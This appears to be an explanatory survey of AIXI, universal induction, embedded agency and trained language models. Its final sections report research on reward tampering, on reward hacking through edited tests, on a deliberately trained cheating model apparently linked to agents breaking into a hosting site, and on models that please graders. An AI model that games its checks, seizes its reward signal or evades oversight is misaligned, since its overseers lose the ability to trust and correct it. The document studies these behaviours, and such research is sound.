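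Sterkenburg questioned whether even the predictor inside AIXI deserves the name "universal". There is a good case that it does. Suppose a predictor averages over all computable predictors and gives one of them a starting weight of 1/1,000. On every possible sequence, including uncomputable ones, the averaging predictor's total loss exceeds the computable one's by at most ten bits. Loss here is the usual logarithmic loss, so assigning probability one half to the actual next bit adds one bit. The averaging predictor therefore succeeds whenever any computable method does, but Putnam's argument shows that it can't be computable.

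Solomonoff and Levin tried to escape Putnam's argument by widening the class to include every source whose probabilities a program can approach from below, with estimates that only ever rise. The universal prior belongs to this wider class, but its forecasts belong to a harder one, because each forecast is one probability divided by another, and while both estimates are still rising, their ratio can move either way. If the class is widened again to include every predictor of that harder kind, Putnam's argument applies again. Sterkenburg shows that this happens at every further level, so no level of this kind contains a predictor that is universal for that level.

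He also doubts that the ideal can guide the design of real systems. A designer can approximate it by limiting the length and running time of the programs. But for any computable predictor, however bad, some reference machine and set of limits make it count as an approximation. The claim that AI research is approaching Solomonoff's ideal therefore means almost nothing unless someone first specifies the reference machine. In his view, the ideal leaves designers only with the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he would prefer them to think hard about the particular biases of their methods.

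Bostrom described AI as a search for shortcuts to the perfect Bayesian agent, so this criticism applies to him too. Ebtekar and colleagues could reply that a learner's vantage point supplies the missing machine. Sterkenburg could answer that choosing a vantage point is just another way of choosing a bias. Both sides hold that some bias is unavoidable, so they seem closer than their papers' titles suggest, but they disagree about whether the theory of universal induction helps anyone choose one.

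### How uncomputable AIXI is

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Logicians compare them using imaginary devices called oracles. A halting oracle can determine whether any given ordinary program will stop. Programs that use a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own, which takes a stronger oracle to solve, and so on without end. These levels of difficulty form the arithmetical hierarchy.

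Limit-computable problems are one level harder than computable ones. A program can solve them only by revising its answer until it stops changing, without ever knowing whether another revision will come. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "only limit-computable", but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that it is harder to compute than that.

Ties between actions are the first obstacle. If AIXI's estimates for two actions agree to a thousand decimal places, the actions may be exactly equal in value or differ at a later decimal place. Either action is fine if they are tied, but no finite calculation can confirm a tie, and a program that always favours the higher estimate might switch between them forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem.

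The other obstacle came from Hutter's definition of AIXI for an infinite horizon, which counts only futures in which the interaction never ends. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment runs forever with no further reward. By this definition, AIXI takes the 0.01. The definition also requires finding out which futures go on forever, which is as hard as a halting problem. Leike and Hutter corrected the definition so that every reward counts, even if the environment stops afterwards.

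| Version of AIXI | What is enough to find the exact policy | What is enough to come within a chosen margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Endless revision with a halting oracle | Endless revision by an ordinary program |
| Infinite horizon, Hutter's definition | Endless revision with a stronger oracle | Endless revision with a halting oracle |
| Infinite horizon, corrected definition | Endless revision with a halting oracle | Endless revision by an ordinary program |

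For a fixed lifetime, the best policy is a finite list of moves, so some program contains it. The first row concerns the harder task of finding the list for any given lifetime.

No version of AIXI is computable, whatever the reference machine. If one were, a programmer could build an environment that simulates AIXI and gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, but full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI would learn that its own policy gets no reward. But this environment is one of its hypotheses, with a fixed positive weight, so trying something else would always have a positive expected reward. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

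Letting the agent fall short of the best expected reward by a small margin doesn't make it computable either, at least on some machines. Leike and Hutter described an environment that can present the agent with any halting problem. One action gives a reward of one half forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, but if the program never halts, the environment eventually ends. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, an agent whose expected reward is always within one ninth of the best must choose correctly, so anyone who could run the agent could use its choices to solve the halting problem.

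The favourable entries in the table mean that a suitable program can always give a provisional answer, which is close to right if the program has run long enough. Leike and Hutter argued that a model of the perfect agent must meet at least this requirement to be useful in practical research. The near-optimal AIXI with their corrected definition meets it, as does a variant of BayesExp that they described in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). Bostrom's talk of approximating an ideal therefore makes formal sense for a slightly imperfect AIXI, although nobody can tell when the program has run long enough.

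### An agent outside its world

AIXI also observes the world from outside. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compared it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to be running his brain. Bostrom knew this was unrealistic, and note 15 in his book says that real agents are physical.

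Yudkowsky worried about the anvil because AIXI's theory treats its policy as fixed. AIXI can predict that its observations will stop, but it has no hypothesis in which an event in the world changes how it chooses actions.

AIXI also can't represent other agents like itself. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can do what AIXI does, so they exclude any world that contains an AIXI, whether itself or another. Adding those worlds doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that plans over the larger set is more complex still, and the set excludes worlds containing that agent. A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn to predict another player only if it assigns some probability to that player's actual policy from the start, which game theorists call the grain of truth condition. Two AIXIs in the same game would both violate this condition.

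### Reflective oracles

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, found a way round this problem. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, introduced an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query it. A typical question is whether a given program will output a 1 with probability above one half.

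This seems to allow the contradiction from Turing's proof, in which a program gets a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs a 1 half the time. The probability of a 1 then exactly equals the threshold of one half, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random in such cases.

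Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares used this device in 2015 to construct a reflective version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that can use the oracle, and the agent is itself such a program, so it can consider worlds that contain agents just like it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. In his thesis, Leike adds that agents based on Thompson sampling, playing an unknown game with one another, come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

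Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It deals well with agents as powerful as itself, and it can be approximated by endless revision, whereas ordinary AIXI can be approximated this way only if a margin of error is allowed. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it has no obvious use for a faster processor, and Wyeth and Hutter found it unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself. Work on it continues, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* appeared in November 2026.

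### Two less complete answers

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, set out the whole problem without claiming to solve it. They contrasted Alexei, who plays a video game from outside as AIXI does, with Emmy, who lives inside her world. Emmy has no clear boundary across which observations come in and actions go out. She is smaller than the world she has to understand. She is also made of parts, so she can improve herself, and the world may contain copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant split the subject into four areas:

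- Decision theory asks what it means to consider an action that one will not in fact take, when the agent and its choice are part of the world.
- Embedded world-models are models of a world too big to fit inside the agent's head.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor, perhaps a more intelligent one, that will pursue the same goals.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

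"Embedded Agency" uses AIXI partly as a contrast, but also as a model of success, because it gives a clear understanding of how an agent like Alexei works. Nobody has a comparable understanding of Emmy. Superintelligent machines would be like Emmy, and Bostrom's arguments about self-preservation and self-improvement concern just the features that AIXI lacks. His arguments don't need AIXI's formula, but the formula can't make them more precise.

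Wyeth and Hutter examined the simplest repair, called joint AIXI, in which the universal prior predicts the agent's actions and observations as one long sequence. Many people had assumed that it would fail, but nobody seemed to have analyzed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on one of the easiest possible environments, which sends back whatever bit the agent has just sent. For certain uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the next observation being a copy never settles near 1, because the unpredictable actions interfere with its predictions of the observations.

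The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but Joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that with a small correction, rescaling the probabilities at each step to add up to one, the predictor learns any deterministic environment whatever the actions are. They left random environments as an open problem.

Joint AIXI resembles the agent in Bostrom's Box 1 because it treats its own actions as evidence about the world. So no one has proved whether an ideal agent of this kind learns well with a universal prior.

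### Agents that predict themselves

The most ambitious answer so far is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google that includes Hutter. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that contain both the agent and its surroundings, so an agent has to learn about itself in the same way as it learns about everything else.

An agent can then use what it learns about itself to learn about others. Consider the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, which Yudkowsky had used against AIXItl. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its twin's will always betray, since betraying scores more whatever the twin does. An agent that is 90% sure the twin will choose as it does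 expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from betraying, so it cooperates. It would do the same at any confidence above about 71%.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent with a simplicity prior will have some such belief without anyone programming it in. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the code describing one agent can be reused for the other. They proved that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

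Their main theorem about behaviour is that if the true universe is among each agent's hypotheses, the agents come to play an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how far the others resemble it. To show that such agents are possible in principle, Meulemans and colleagues combined reflective oracles with a prior that covers all computable universes. The resulting agents can predict one another consistently through any number of layers of "I think that you think".

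The theorem assumes that the agents have a reflective oracle and unlimited computing power, which no real system has. It also assumes that they use evidential decision theory, the rule in Box 1 that philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks a choice should be judged only by what it causes will see cooperation with a twin as a mistake, however well the agent predicts. The equilibrium is also subjective. An agent that always betrays its twin may keep believing that the twin would have betrayed it even if it had cooperated, and as with the dogmatic prior, it will never collect the evidence that could prove it wrong.

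## Trained predictors compared with universal induction, 2016–2026

While theorists were working out what AIXI can and cannot do, the most successful builders of AI were training neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure changes these little by little until the network makes good predictions on a large collection of examples. A large language model is trained mostly on text and learns to assign a probability to each possible next symbol.

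Bostrom had suggested viewing AI as a search for shortcuts to the perfect Bayesian agent. Language models are a good test of that view because they predict how a sequence continues from its beginning, as Solomonoff's predictor does, but were mostly developed by people who were not trying to approximate it.

### Why prediction is compression

A good predictor can shrink a file. For example, a sender might want to transmit a four-letter word to a receiver who has the same language model. The model gives the actual letters probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 in turn. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters, giving each a share equal to its probability. The sender keeps the share of the actual letter, divides that among the possible second letters, and so on. After four letters, an interval of length 1/128 remains. Any number inside it identifies the word,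 and 8 bits are enough to write one down, where an ordinary text file would use 32. The receiver uses the model to divide the intervals in the same way and recovers the letters.

This method is called arithmetic coding. A symbol with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The whole message takes less than two bits more than the sum for its individual symbols. Developers train language models to minimise the average of this quantity, known as the logarithmic loss. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that this amounts to training for maximum compression. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled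 data works.

Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal when predictors are judged by how well they compress a sequence, because no computable predictor can beat it by much more than the length of that predictor's own program.

But two predictors can be judged by the same standard and still work differently. Delétang and colleagues also turned gzip, a common file compressor, into a predictor by giving higher probabilities to continuations that add less to the compressed file. This does not make gzip a form of Solomonoff induction. Since every predictor is also a compressor, the equivalence between prediction and compression is not by itself evidence that trained networks resemble Solomonoff induction.

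### A text model that compresses images

Better evidence comes from data unlike anything in a model's training. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model, Chinchilla 70B (70 billion parameters), was trained on websites, computer code and books. It received the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, and its parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn about images or sound only from the piece it was compressing. The four conventional programs could work on each file as a whole. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

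| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2, a stronger general compressor | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small network more than doubled the size of the images and speech because it kept predicting Wikipedia-like text, while Chinchilla adapted to the new data. Some of Chinchilla's training text may have contained encoded images or sound, but Delétang and colleagues thought this unlikely. Language models have kept their lead on text, and *Know Your Limits* (2025) calls them by far the most effective compressors of language.

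These percentages leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and one compressed gigabyte of text together take up about 140 times the text's original size. At the rates in the table, the model would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text before this total was smaller than LZMA2's output. Solomonoff's prior penalizes long programs, so it would give a 140-gigabyte program very little weight as a hypothesis about one gigabyte of text.

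Whether this counts against the comparison depends on how one defines the program. A receiver could instead start with an untrained network and train it on the data as they arrive, so the sender would need to supply only the short training program. This is the fairer comparison in principle. Delétang and colleagues mention it but found it impractical for their models. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they argue, it should be compared with a network's design together with its training procedure. A trained model should be compared only with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

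### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to teach networks Solomonoff induction directly. They generated random programs in a variant of BF, the minimal language that Legg and Veness used for their intelligence test. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict up to 256 symbols of its output. Each network trained on 64 million sequences.

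The toy example with programs of 3, 5 and 8 bits shows why this could work. If coin tosses generate the programs, the 5-bit program turns up eight times as often as the 8-bit one. So when the opening of a training sequence fits both of these programs but rules out the 3-bit one, the 5-bit program is the source in eight cases out of nine. If the two programs then print different symbols, a network minimizes its loss by giving the 5-bit program's symbol a probability of 8/9. This is the Bayesian answer, and the network can learn it without listing the programs. By the same reasoning, a large enough network with unlimited data and perfect training would approach Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on the programs are gradually removed.

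Real networks have partly approximated universal induction. In one test, each symbol in a sequence depended on a limited number of recent ones. Context tree weighting, the method MC-AIXI used for learning, is the best possible predictor for such sequences. After training on them, large Transformers, the design behind most language models, matched it. So did large LSTMs, an older design that carries a memory from symbol to symbol.

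There was no such standard for the random programs, since nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, using a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, without seeing the programs. But the limit was loose, so this result doesn't show that the networks were near the ideal.

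Transformers trained on random programs gained only a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. This failure matters because the appeal of Solomonoff's predictor is its guarantee that errors die out as a sequence gets longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote that they could not guarantee that their networks had his predictor's universality.

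Ebtekar and colleagues caution that a network's good performance on new inputs must come partly from a bias it had before training, because data alone never determine a prediction.

### Nearly ideal on average

A trained network is at best close to the ideal predictor, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proved that a predictor can be close on average and still forecast poorly in some environments. Suppose the ideal predictor expects a certain opening in only one sequence in a million, and a second predictor is identical except that it gives 50–50 odds for each of the next 10,000 forecasts after that opening. Each changed forecast adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits per sequence, which no developer would notice. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, all 10,000 forecasts are worthless.

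In the worst case, the extra error is inversely proportional to the environment's weight. Under the universal prior, it therefore doubles with each bit of complexity, while the limit on the ideal predictor's error grows only in proportion to complexity. The extra error stays small when averaged over all environments using the training weights. Li and Teng think this helps explain why a model can do very well on benchmarks and very badly in rare situations.

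According to the theory, if a new mix of tasks makes no environment more than *C* times as common as it was in training, the extra error is at most roughly proportional to *C*, plus a term that grows with log *C*. Developers can therefore partly protect a rare but important kind of task by adding training examples of it.

Bostrom described a good shortcut as one that still performs well where it matters. Training on average loss gives good performance where examples are plentiful, but the situations he worried about most, such as the first time a machine could successfully resist its developers, are likely to be rare in the data.

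### Agents that predict instead of planning

Two ideal agents proposed since AIXI replace most of its planning with prediction. Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behavior, in 2023, and Kim and Lee proposed AIQI in 2026. Without modeling the environment, AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps after each available action, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns to make these predictions from the rewards that followed its earlier situations and actions. It averages over hypotheses about its future reward, much as Solomonoff's predictor does over hypotheses about the next symbol.

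Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can be set up so that it eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best performance still possible. AIXI has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the truth about its own rewards, which depend on its own behaviour. Meeting this assumption takes something like a reflective oracle. AIQI also has to keep taking random actions forever. If it acts randomly on 1% of steps and one of its two actions leads to an inescapable trap, it has a more than 99% chance of falling in within 1,000 steps. Like the asymptotically optimal agents that Leike studied, it would still meet its guarantee in the trap, because the guarantee is relative to the best performance still possible.

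AIQI is closer than AIXI to the methods people use to train agents with rewards, but it lacks the separation between knowledge and goal in Bostrom's Box 1. AIQI's knowledge consists of predictions about one reward signal. A designer could still give it any reward signal, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis, but if the signal changed, AIQI would have to relearn much of what it knew.

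### What the likeness explains

The title of *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) makes a strong claim for the comparison, and Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate universal induction.

Ebtekar and colleagues give indirect evidence that networks share Solomonoff induction's bias toward short programs. In a wide network, a disproportionate share of parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Even a random search among settings that fit the data will therefore tend to find one of these simpler functions. Narrow networks are related to small circuits, and small circuits to short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs, and what it means for the training methods used in practice.

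Sterkenburg discusses a similar finding by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and looked at which yes-or-no function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting and possibly significant, but he sees no use in calling the result a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior, since any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's predictor on some reference machine.

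Sterkenburg's argument is the stronger one so far. Most of the results above require only the weaker claim that a network trained on many kinds of sequence comes to behave like a Bayesian mixture of them. That claim is enough to explain why networks matched context tree weighting, and Li and Teng's main worst-case and average-case results hold for mixtures with any weights. The universal prior would add to the explanation if it correctly predicted something about networks that the weaker claim does not.

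This fits Bostrom's description fairly well, because his perfect Bayesian agent can have many different priors. The description fits less well with how people build AI. In his example of a shortcut, the Bayesian network, a designer draws the diagram and can check it for mistakes. The developers of a neural network choose its design, data and training procedure, and training produces the shortcuts. Nobody wrote down the rules Chinchilla uses to compress speech, for example. Researchers have to run experiments to identify a network's implicit assumptions.

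Ebtekar and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that building people's ideas about how to think into AI systems does not work in the long run. In image recognition, hand-designed features were replaced by networks with only a few built-in assumptions about images, and those networks have largely been replaced by ones with even fewer.

### AIXI as the end of a scale

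Genewein and colleagues published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and later revised it. They wanted to map how AI might develop beyond the human level, and placed three kinds of system on a continuous scale:

- Human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.
- ASI (artificial superintelligence) outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do or care about. As an illustration, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.
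- Universal AI is AIXI, which ever more powerful ASIs could only approximate.

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter measure as their scale, but write that their use of it "is not literal". They calculate no scores, and they define the first two levels by comparison with people. They use the measure to formally ground the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and continues far past the human level.

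Bostrom had set the measure aside, but he also defined superintelligence by comparison with people, so the two approaches are close in practice. They differ more in how they use the ideal agent. Bostrom used ideal agents mainly to reason about goals, for example about what a perfect reward maximizer would do to its reward signal. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to ask how far current methods could go. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle between today's methods and ASI if training on logarithmic loss can in principle approach universal prediction and if prediction can accomplish most of what AIXI does. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

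The universal intelligence scale has a known end, but distances along it are unknown, so it is of little use for predicting when advances will happen. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. They estimate the pace of progress from trends unrelated to AIXI. Each year, hardware improves about 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective computing power roughly tenfold.

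They also mention that the choice of reference machine may cause problems in practice as well as in theory. This understates the problem, since Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, concede that modern AI was arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. But they do support Bostrom on shortcuts. They write that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently, for instance with learned estimates of how good a position is.

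AIXI's design adds explicit planning to a powerful predictor. Developers now do something similar when they build software that lets a language model search and plan. They also train models further with rewards. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how closely such software matches AIXI and how far the extra training teaches models to plan on their own.

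## Whether trained agents pursue reward, 2016–2026

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but a model trained with rewards may have a different goal. Training scores the model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and many different goals could lead a model to give those answers. Bostrom drew this distinction in note 9 to Chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, but thought it made little practical difference.

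### Note 9

In the main text (pp. 188–189), Bostrom gave the example of a backgammon program that learns from rewards to evaluate board positions. He argued that the program only gets better at estimating which positions lead to reward and doesn't acquire new final goals, and that its final goal, if it has one, is still to maximize future reward. He concluded that wireheading is a likely outcome for any such agent that understands the world well enough to think of it.

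Bostrom qualifies his warning in note 9 (pp. 290–291). Richard Sutton defines reinforcement learning as a kind of problem, so any method that solves the problem well counts as reinforcement learning. An agent with a completely different goal might imitate a reward maximizer well in a wide range of situations, so it could solve the problem without ever wireheading. But Bostrom wrote that his warning applies to "most of the methods actually used" by researchers in the field.

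He offered no evidence for that claim, and it is more plausible for some methods than for others. Q-learning, which Legg and Veness included in their intelligence test, usually takes the action with the highest estimated future reward. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, make behaviour more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. A model trained this way can act without estimating future reward.

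### The case that an advanced agent would take over its reward

Hutter had once expected people to control AIXI through its rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, made the strongest case that this would fail. Their argument needs only an agent that tries to work out what its rewards depend on, not a ready-made delusion box.

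Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot types a 1 on a keypad whenever the house is clean, and the robot receives that number as its reward. The robot could conclude that reward depends on the house being clean, or that it depends on the number typed. Both explanations fit every reward so far, and more cleaning without touching the keypad will never rule out the second.

The robot can press the key itself while the house is dirty to find out whether the keypad alone determines its reward. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.9 per step from honest work and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the keypad is all that matters. Pressing the key would then bring a reward of 1 at every step if the keypad is all that matters, and nothing otherwise. With 1,000 steps left, the expected total reward is 900 from honest work and about 909 from trying the keypad once and then doing whatever works better,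 so the robot should try it. The same is true whenever more than 81 steps remain.

If the keypad works, people become a threat to the robot's reward, as in Yudkowsky's argument about AIXI. The robot can always use more resources to make its reward slightly more secure, much as Bostrom's AI never stops counting its paperclips. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

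The conclusion depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others:

| Assumption about the agent | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| It plans towards a goal that it infers from its rewards | Training may produce something else |
| It can explain its surroundings at least as well as people can | Little, if the agent is very advanced |
| It understands what information is worth and acts accordingly | Little, since good planning requires this |
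| It has no strong initial bias towards the intended explanation | A network trained on human writing may have one |
| Testing the explanations costs little | The owner may notice and switch it off |
| Its range of actions is wide enough to include taking over the reward | Many systems can do only a few simple things |
| It will probably beat people in a contest that it is possible to win | People can prepare in advance and use other machines |

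Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that a system limited to simple actions may be unable to take over its reward, but points out that internet access could give an advanced system many complex options. It also compares a contest with such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because people can decide beforehand what the agent can access. The argument's most doubtful assumptions are that the agent plans towards reward and that it has no bias towards what its designers meant.

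Cohen and colleagues discussed several ways to avoid the problem and their main concerns about each. One is myopia. In the keypad example, an agent that counts fewer than 82 steps of reward never tries the keypad. Others are imitating people, avoiding risk, inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had already studied when an agent has reason to tamper with its reward and which designs remove that reason. So even when an agent plans with reward in mind, whether it tampers depends on its design.

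### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is an attack on the assumption that reward training produces an agent with reward as its goal. Turner later specified that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A typical round of such training for a language model goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
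2. A grader, usually another program, gives each answer a score.
3. The training procedure compares the scores and adjusts the model's parameters, so that whatever produced the better answers becomes more likely and whatever produced the worse ones becomes less likely.

AIXI receives its reward as an input and predicts how much more it will get, whereas a language model usually does not receive its score. The training procedure uses the score to strengthen whatever the model was doing when it did well, which might be careful reasoning, a lucky habit or a wish to please the user. Training strengthens a desire for reward only if that desire was already affecting the model's answers.

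Suppose a cleaning robot trained in this way has a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt of putting tape over its dirt sensor. The chance that it ever does so in 100,000 attempts is only about one in 10,000. The tape would earn full reward, but the training procedure can't reinforce an action the robot hasn't taken. AIXI, by contrast, would consider the tape without ever having tried it.

Turner called an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. In his example, the task is eating pizza. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so it doesn't require the agent to have an explicit idea of reward.

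The argument refutes the view that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition, but it doesn't show that they never arise. In 2022 Turner also argued that an agent would develop its main goals early in training, before it knew anything about reward. But language models have read about rewards and graders before their reward training begins, so they can start with thoughts about what a grader wants. If those thoughts lead to better scores, training strengthens them. Turner has since withdrawn his argument about early goals and now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary reward training won't produce it spontaneously.

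Cohen and colleagues could therefore be right about what an advanced reward maximizer would do, and Turner could be right that training does not usually create one. Bostrom's note depends on two claims, that such agents would be dangerous and that common methods produce them, and only experiments can support the second.

### Exploiting a faulty score

The best-known evidence comes from systems that get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, which is usually called reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and repeatedly hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The program had learned a habit that earned points, without having any concept of reward.

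Language models can do the same with computer code. If the grader checks a program by running a set of tests, a model may edit the tests instead of fixing the program. Several things could explain this, and they predict different behaviour when the situation changes:

| What the model learned | If it finds out that the tests no longer affect its score | If it can change its recorded score directly |
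|---|---|---|
| A habit of editing tests | Still edits them | Ignores the opportunity |
| A goal of making tests pass | Still edits them | Ignores the opportunity |
| A goal of doing what the grader approves of | Looks for what the grader now checks | Does so only if the grader would approve |
| A goal of getting the highest possible score | Looks for what now determines the score | Changes the score |

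Editing tests is compatible with every row, so it does not show that reward is the model's goal. Tampering directly with the reward would be better evidence, but it has been rare. When Anthropic researchers tried to lead a version of Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials. This result favours Turner, but the 2024 experiment used a much weaker model than those of 2026.

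In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model gets a lot of reward for hacking. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated on many kinds of task. It also resorted to hacking in a replica of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents, while working on a benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The checkpoint from which Hacker-Opus was trained never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, so the researchers thought reward hacking was a plausible cause of the real incidents.

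But according to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, though Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

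This is stronger evidence of reward seeking than a habit of editing tests would be, because the prospect of a grade changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. But the model may only have learned to act ruthlessly in situations that look like tests. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to keep the grader in place and give the model different information about what the grader rewards.

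The essay describes two other explanations. The blogger Nostalgebraist suggests that quick habits, such as a sensational writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to beat a benchmark do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the type of grader matters. An automatic test can be hacked, but a grader that applies loose criteria can only be flattered or misled in subtler ways. He thinks models correctly treat people as the second type. If so, a model that never hacks its users might still be trying to please them at the expense of the truth.

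### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The paper reports an experiment that changes those beliefs directly.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write in different styles, each matching what its documents say the grader prefers, and if it follows users, the styles will be swapped.

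The documents have to include both preferences. When an early version included only one, models assumed that other people shared it. The researchers also avoided simply stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe the statement or might recognize a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had learned to please, except for the version trained to please users. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and this version still leaned slightly that way on three of the four sets of tasks.

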